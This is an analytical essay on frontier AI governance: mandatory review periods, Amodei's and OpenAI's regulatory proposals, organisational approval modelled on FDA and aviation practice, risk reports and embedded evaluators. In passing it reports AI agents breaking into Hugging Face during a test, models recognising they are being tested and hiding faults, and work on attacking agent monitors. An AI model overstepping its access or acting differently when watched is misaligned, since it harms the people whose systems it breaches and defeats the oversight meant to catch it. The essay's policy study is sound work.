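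The events of 2026 partly support Greenblatt's argument. OpenAI requires safety cases for some of its research but doesn't claim to have fully rigorous ones yet, so models are meeting that requirement with incomplete evidence. But OpenAI also paused twice and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which is more restraint than a strict reading of Greenblatt's second point would suggest. None of those interruptions lasted until anyone had a high-assurance case, though, and his argument was about much more powerful systems than most of those in use today.

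A lower standard can still be useful, since a reviewer who can't show that the risk is below one in a million may be able to show that a model shouldn't have internet access. But Greenblatt's argument is a good reason not to claim that a model has passed a high-assurance gate when it has only passed a weaker one.

### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, Dario Amodei published a sequel to his September essay and asked for five legal requirements for frontier developers. The fullest account is in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

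1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit developers. Authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society were unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's.
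4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before the company could use it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. Authorities could stop training or deployment when a model reached a given capability without the safety and security to match.

The second and fifth requirements would go well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic proposed in October. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

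The waiting period in the fourth requirement is a true minimum. It would slow the loop in which each model helps to build its successor, but it would not delay the public release. If a company must wait *W* days before using its latest model, and then needs *T* days to produce a new generation with that model's help, it can complete 365/(*T* + *W*) generations a year.

| Days of AI-assisted work per generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
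|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 6.3 a year | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 73 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A minimum review period makes more difference as AI speeds up development. A company that needed five days for each generation of models could go through 73 generations a year without a review period, but fewer than six with a 60-day one. METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

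This calculation overstates the slowdown, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. Amodei would also exempt safety and security research, but it isn't always clear what counts. Better training environments, for example, might make a model both more obedient and more capable. A company that classified its own projects would be tempted to label the doubtful ones exempt.

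Anthropic is trying a 14-day minimum review period. It has also moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage, for its next model from November to January, and will delay it further if its safety work isn't good enough by then. Smaller research projects continue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic is therefore doing specific work during the delay, though the number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious.

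Within hours, OpenAI published its own proposal, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This condition is sensible because other safeguards depend on monitoring, and OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

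The thresholds are less convincing. Perplexity, the text-prediction measure behind them, misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could gain a dangerous new ability without crossing a threshold. InfoCom also reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI didn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

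### When does waiting help?

A longer review is worthwhile only if it could change the release decision. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a new model has a fault serious enough to stop its release, and that each week of testing has a 50% chance of finding the fault if it hasn't been found already. The first week then has a 4% chance of finding such a fault, the fourth 0.5% and the eighth about 0.03%. Each week of delay deprives users of roughly the same benefit, so at some point another week of testing isn't worth the delay. That point will come later for a model with unfamiliar abilities than for a cheaper version of an old one, which is a good argument against giving every model the same review period.

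Now suppose the tests can't detect half of the serious faults because the model recognises that it is being tested. About 4% of releases would still have an undetected fault after a year of the same testing. A law that only set a minimum review period would not require the developer to create a better test.

Many outside testers, however, currently have too little time. SecureBio had six days with GPT-6 Astra. A 30-day review period would give testers about 21 working days, just enough for the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs. They could also watch an agent attempt an eight-day task and still have time to investigate what it did. But they would need full access from the first day. A developer could spend two weeks of the 30 days arguing over access and still meet the timetable, leaving reviewers with little more time than they have now.

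The review must also be able to block a release. The newsletter thezvi raises this point against Amodei's plan in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The major developers already test their models before release and invite outsiders to test them, but a bad result doesn't have to stop the release. Risk reports have a similar weakness, because a company could write one version to satisfy the law and use another to make its decisions. A minimum review period gives people time to raise objections, but a developer that doesn't have to answer them can wait until the period ends.

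Delaying a release also delays its safety improvements for users. Defenders also need advanced cyber models to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The June order is meant to reduce these problems by providing for early release to trusted partners, and agencies may also make covered models available to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This is probably better than making everyone wait equally, provided somebody checks that the trusted partners keep control of their access.

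### Competitors at home and abroad

A mandatory wait before release hurts a careful company less than a voluntary wait does. A developer that waits 60 days alone can lose customers to its rivals, but if every developer waits 60 days, each loses about the same amount of time. OpenAI uses this argument for common standards and says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). While Anthropic delayed its next model, Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

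Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, which suggests that the financial cost of caution can be exaggerated. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have liked something else in Amodei's essay. Shares in several software companies fell after he wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that some critics suspect the leading companies want rules that only they can afford. It also presents an argument by Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that the regulator would become the single point of failure and that Amodei has no plan for keeping officials honest. Applying the rules only to frontier developers would spare most small companies, but it would not stop an official from favouring one large company over another. Published criteria and a right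 of appeal would help, and the Senate draft includes a right of appeal.

Foreign competition is a harder problem because American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei partly agrees and opposes a complete pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres.

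Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60-day review before each release would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead, but the loss would not grow, because every model would be delayed by the same two months. A wait before AI-assisted research would have effects that accumulate. If it halved the pace of American progress while Chinese developers continued at their old pace, the lead would disappear in one to two years. That is close to a worst case, but it explains why he attaches export controls to the proposal with the longer wait.

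China may not cooperate in return. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI development. Export controls would protect the US lead but also make that description more persuasive in Beijing.

The proposed delays are also short compared with the time Amodei thinks would help. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wrote in September that an extra "year or two" for work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about an eighth of a year.

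### Internal use before the gate

A requirement that applies only at release does not prevent harm that a model causes earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. It could even increase the danger, because a company with a finished model and 60 days to wait has a strong incentive to use it internally. The company would be using the new model to develop its successor while the public used an older one.

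The June order and the American AI Security Act both provide for review before release. OpenAI's framework for Californian and European rules also mainly covers models the company has released. It applies to internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

Amodei's requirements would deal with this better because they begin with training and would let authorities intervene at every later stage. But they would be much harder to enforce. A government can easily see that a company has released a model, but it would need inspectors or reliable records to know that the company had started using one in its research. Without them, it would have to rely on the company to say when the 60 days began.

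## Can regulators approve the developer instead of each release?

Under organisational approval, a regulator assesses how a company makes safety decisions in general. If the company makes them well, the regulator might let it release updates without a separate review each time. An inspector visiting a developer to check when it began using a new model could make this assessment on the same visit. The idea appeals to people who worry about release speed, because a company's staff and procedures usually change more slowly than its models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried it for medical software and concluded that the approach would need a new law. Aviation regulators have used a version of it for decades, but they still approve each new type of airliner.

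### How organisational approval works

1. The regulator examines the developer's people, processes and record. For an AI company, this might include who can stop a release, how quickly staff respond to alerts, and how many updates the company has had to withdraw.
2. It gives the developer permission to release certain kinds of update, within written limits.
3. The developer releases updates within those limits, records its decisions and reports serious incidents.
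4. Auditors return at intervals, and after any serious incident, to examine a sample of those decisions.
5. If the developer breaks the limits or its record gets worse, the regulator narrows the permission or withdraws it.

The threat of losing permission gives the company a reason to maintain its standards after the first inspection. AI companies already take some of the other steps, such as reporting incidents and undergoing outside audits, but no government can yet withdraw a developer's permission to release, because developers don't need permission.

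### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA began its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in 2017. Software makers could fix and improve their products much faster than a law written in 1976 was designed to handle. Nine organisations took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA kept to nine because US agencies need special clearance to collect the same information from ten or more.

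Under the plan, the FDA would appraise the company, decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, shorten any review it did need, and then monitor how it performed in use, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*

FDA staff appraised companies in person and remotely. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency's final report, lists twelve areas they looked at, including leadership, risks to patients, change control, testing and maintenance. Staff also collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance, in categories such as complaints, defects, rollbacks and security. The FDA learned more from data on whether a process worked than from the written procedure alone. Safety frameworks are mostly written procedures, so an AI regulator should probably expect to learn more from data on whether they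 work than from the frameworks alone.

The FDA then tested whether these appraisals could replace part of a normal review. In 2019 it re-examined submissions it had already decided and said the results supported the shorter review, according to *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019). But reviewers had trouble using summaries of the appraisals, which raised more questions than they answered. They could work with either the full report or a plain statement that the company was precertified.

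The next test used new submissions. The FDA planned to assemble a mock Pre-Cert file for each product and compare it with the ordinary review, which would still decide whether the product could be sold. This test ran into several problems:

- The FDA could use only its "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. With nine companies taking part, few products qualified.
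- A De Novo decision sets rules for every later device of the same kind. Any special rules for a Pre-Cert product would therefore also have applied to rivals that nobody had appraised.
- The FDA couldn't require companies to provide more data than the law already demanded. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.
- The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision.

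The first three problems were largely legal, so the FDA asked Congress for new authority. It wanted an additional route to market designed for software that changes quickly.

Even with a new law, the FDA would have faced other difficulties. It found that it needed more work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which appraising the company would be enough. It also found that appraisals could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for risky or novel devices. A new frontier model has more in common with risky or novel devices than with low-risk ones.

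The pilot was also based on the stated premise that a company that consistently follows good processes will produce safe software. Whether this is true is what an AI regulator would most want to know. To test it, the FDA would have had to compare the later safety records of companies with good and bad appraisals, which it could hardly do with nine volunteers and a handful of products. The report on the pilot doesn't contain evidence that approving companies keeps patients safe. It does contain useful findings about the limits on what an appraisal can replace, so Derek Jones was too harsh when he complained on a safety engineers' mailing list that it seemed to be free of the "key findings" promised in its title (Jones (2022), in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*).

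### How aviation regulators delegate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to do some of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The FAA approves the unit's procedures, decides which checks to delegate and supervises the work, but the manufacturer pays the unit's staff.

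The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives companies a "design organisation approval". To get one, a company must show that it has a system for controlling its design work, including independent checks and monitoring of whether staff follow the system. An approved company can classify changes to its aircraft as major or minor and approve the minor ones itself. EASA normally approves the major ones, although it can let an experienced company approve some of them.

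Neither regulator lets a manufacturer approve its own new airliner. Aviation is therefore a precedent for letting approved developers make smaller changes on their own, but not for letting an AI company release a new top model without review.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

MCAS, the flight-control function that contributed to both 737 MAX crashes, could push the aircraft's nose down automatically in response to a single faulty sensor. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

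The committee's preliminary report had already found that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety. According to Good Morning America, the report also said Boeing had played down the fact that MCAS was a new system, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. Investigators learned that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with a result Boeing considered catastrophic, but none of them told the FAA.

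Other experts defended delegation. An outside committee that reviewed the FAA's process called it effective and opposed any attempt to "systematically dismantle" it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. American airliners had an excellent safety record under this system, but FAA staff, airlines, pilots and accident investigators also contributed to that record, so we can't tell from it how much delegation helped.

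Some of these failures would be likely under any system of organisational approval, whereas the FAA could have avoided others by supervising Boeing better.

| What went wrong | Was the fault in the idea or the oversight? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA checked too little of the delegated work | Oversight | More skilled staff, with managers who support them |
| Boeing's description of MCAS drew attention away from it | Both, because a regulator that delegates relies on the company to say what is new | The regulator checks how the company classifies changes |
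| Employees acting for the FAA did not report a dangerous result | Mostly the idea, because they worked for Boeing | Protected contact with the regulator, though their employer would still pay them |
| The aircraft complied with the rules and was still unsafe | Mostly neither, because FAA staff could have applied the same rules | Better rules |

The last row comes from the committee's final report, which argued that two deadly crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the system needed repair. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reports. An AI company could have the same problem if its auditors checked only whether it followed its own framework.

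Congress kept the ODA programme but tightened it in 2020 to correct what the House Transportation Committee (2021) later called "significant cultural and structural" deficiencies. Among other changes, the FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it can't delegate certain decisions about critical systems until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

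The FAA has also taken back part of Boeing's authority. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each finished 737 MAX needs before it can fly, and it returned some of that work in September 2025. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA had been issuing the certificates itself for more than four years by then, so its own final check had missed the fault.

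### Audits and periodic reports in AI

California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state some power to verify their claims about those practices. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this a critical first step that has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. They also think California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state does not approve developers, so it can fine one that breaks the law but cannot withdraw its approval.

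Illinois' law, SB 315, comes closer to organisational approval because it will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. These audits are a useful check on whether a company does what it promised, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily. For a company that releases as often as Anthropic, each audit would also cover about twelve launches that had already happened. At the federal level, Dario Amodei's November proposals would combine audits with a power to block training or release, which could support real organisational approval.

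Anthropic already publishes Risk Reports that an auditor could use. Since rewriting its safety framework in February 2026, the company has committed to publishing one every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Each report assesses the danger from the company's models together, so Anthropic does not have to start again for every launch.

The second report, published in August, was 186 pages long. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four risk ratings got worse, although neither rose above "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led it to retroactively revise its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

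That disclosure is a good argument for periodic reports. At its average rate, Anthropic would have launched about eleven models during those months, and any new safety case that reused an old claim about that classifier would have repeated the mistake. But the disclosure also shows how long a company can go without noticing a fault in its own safeguards.

Outside reviewers have also found weaknesses in the reports. In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic's claim could still be true, but a regulator that relied on the report would have been relying on a weak argument. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public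 version, so the review probably had some effect.

The review also lagged behind Anthropic's releases. METR published it on 8 May, three weeks after Anthropic launched Opus 4.7. METR was similarly late with the August report, publishing reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks after the report. By then, Anthropic had launched four more models. Such delays matter more if reviewers find a fault in a model that customers are already using than if they find one in the company's reasoning, which it can correct in the next report.

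Anthropic can also influence who reviews its reports. The company says that in April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least request one next time.

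### Evaluators inside the companies

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" could watch how a company trains a model and makes decisions about it, which an outsider who tests the finished model can't see. They resemble the auditors in a system of organisational approval, but neither company has given them the power to stop a release.

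The two companies have since offered quite different terms. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI, using accounts from Reuters, Boise State Public Radio and Mowshowitz.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access to systems | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
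| Main restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons, and approves which staff Apollo can speak to |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
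| If they disagree | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the better of the two, but they don't apply to every evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company is creating three levels of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

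OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against the company and test whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

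#### Access

Critics said OpenAI's terms fell well short of what Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

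The restriction on conversations is probably the most damaging to an audit of the organisation. Test results can show how a model behaves, but usually only staff can say that a manager ignored a warning or that nobody reads the safety case. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

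Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Evaluators can still find a lot within such limits. Before these agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and identified several new weaknesses.

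#### Payment

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled way to fund independent evaluation exists. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

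On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", with no other significant business with the company they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it appears to fail this test. Faculty's engineers may still do excellent work, but Accenture could lose more than one contract if they upset the client.

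METR takes no payment for its assessments, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. A shared fund would address conflicts of interest from payment but not from personal connections, which are hard to avoid in a small field where most experts have worked together.

#### Publication

Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their main findings without editorial control. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article, cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Reuters reports that Anthropic then softened its position. Anthropic said this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to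 approve the full text of reports.

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, because details of how they train a model may be both valuable to a rival and necessary for judging the model's risks. They can also influence what evaluators publish without vetoing it. OpenAI redacted parts of the report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face breach. The researchers said the redactions and edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after future incidents affected what they wrote and left out. A legal right of access would have removed this pressure, but paying evaluators from a public fund would not have, because OpenAI was not paying METR.

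Nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded evaluation. The White House Accord that the companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to do it. OpenAI hopes its agreements will help establish good practice across the industry. An industry standard would be better than separate negotiations with each evaluator. But if developers write it alone, they are likely to leave out the kinds of access they are least comfortable giving, so evaluators and governments should have a say in it.

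### Does a good process predict a safe model?

A regulator that approves a developer is relying on its good record to continue. AI companies don't yet have long enough records to justify this. Suppose every launch has the same chance of a serious failure, and a company has launched 15 models without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true chance could still be as high as 18% per launch. To show that it was below 1%, the company would need about 300 launches in a row without a failure, which would take 24 years at one launch every 29 days.

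A failure also can't count against a company until the company discovers it. In the tenth month of Anthropic's classifier gap, Anthropic's record on that safeguard would have shown no failures.

Smaller events happen more often and so provide evidence sooner. An auditor could count withdrawn updates, missed alerts and false statements in old safety cases. The auditor would learn even more if the developer predicted, before each launch, how often the model would refuse harmful requests in use and how many attacks would get past the filters. After ten launches, the auditor could compare ten sets of predictions with the results. A developer that is usually right about its models gives a regulator some reason to trust its judgement, at least about things it can measure, but the auditor could not check predictions about catastrophes this way.

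A good record also becomes less relevant when the company changes. If a regulator had approved Anthropic in January 2026, partly because it promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, that reason would have stopped applying in February. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, including the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. An auditor would need to ask who took over their work, though the firings don't prove that the company's processes got worse.

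Models can also change much more than their developer does. GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it completed forbidden attacks nearly five times as often in the British government's simulated tests, which left out OpenAI's usual safeguards. OpenAI's processes did not worsen to the same degree in that time, and the company had tightened some of them in August. A regulator that looked only at the company would have missed the increase in completed attacks.

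### Approving some updates only

A regulator could let a trusted AI company make defined kinds of change without prior approval and review the rest, as EASA does with aircraft designers. The permission might cover new prompts that pass agreed tests, stricter filters, new tools that stay within existing limits, and smaller models that are less capable than one the regulator has already reviewed and have equally good safeguards. It would exclude new top models and any training that could add dangerous abilities.

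Anthropic's February Risk Report contained a limit of this kind, since its argument about automated research covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The limit was useful for smaller models, but the argument did not cover the more capable model that Anthropic launched in April.

Approving developers instead of each release would reduce the number of specialists a regulator needs from about 205 to 30. The earlier staffing estimate was about 205 people to review every launch and safety-relevant product change, or 22 to review only the top models. Auditing each of the three largest companies twice a year, at 60 person-weeks per audit, would take about eight more people. The regulator would still have to review a new top model from OpenAI and Anthropic every eight weeks.

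The main weakness is that somebody has to decide which changes fall within the limits. Boeing misclassified MCAS, and OpenAI misjudged its o4-mini update. The regulator should therefore write the categories, check a random sample of the company's decisions and require a review whenever the category is unclear. It would also help if the developer signed a list of assumptions with every update, and sent the update for review if it could no longer confirm one of them. METR asked Anthropic to complete a similar checklist in 2025, before reviewing a pilot risk report, to confirm the assumptions the assessment would depend on.

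If one of the three companies lost its approval, the regulator would have to review about 50 more product changes a year, which would take another 68 people. It would be better to make the company wait for the existing reviewers than to hire more, even though it would release more slowly until it earned the approval back. The delay would be a serious penalty for a company whose rivals update their products every week, and the regulator could impose it for poor safety practices without having to prove that a particular model was about to cause a disaster.
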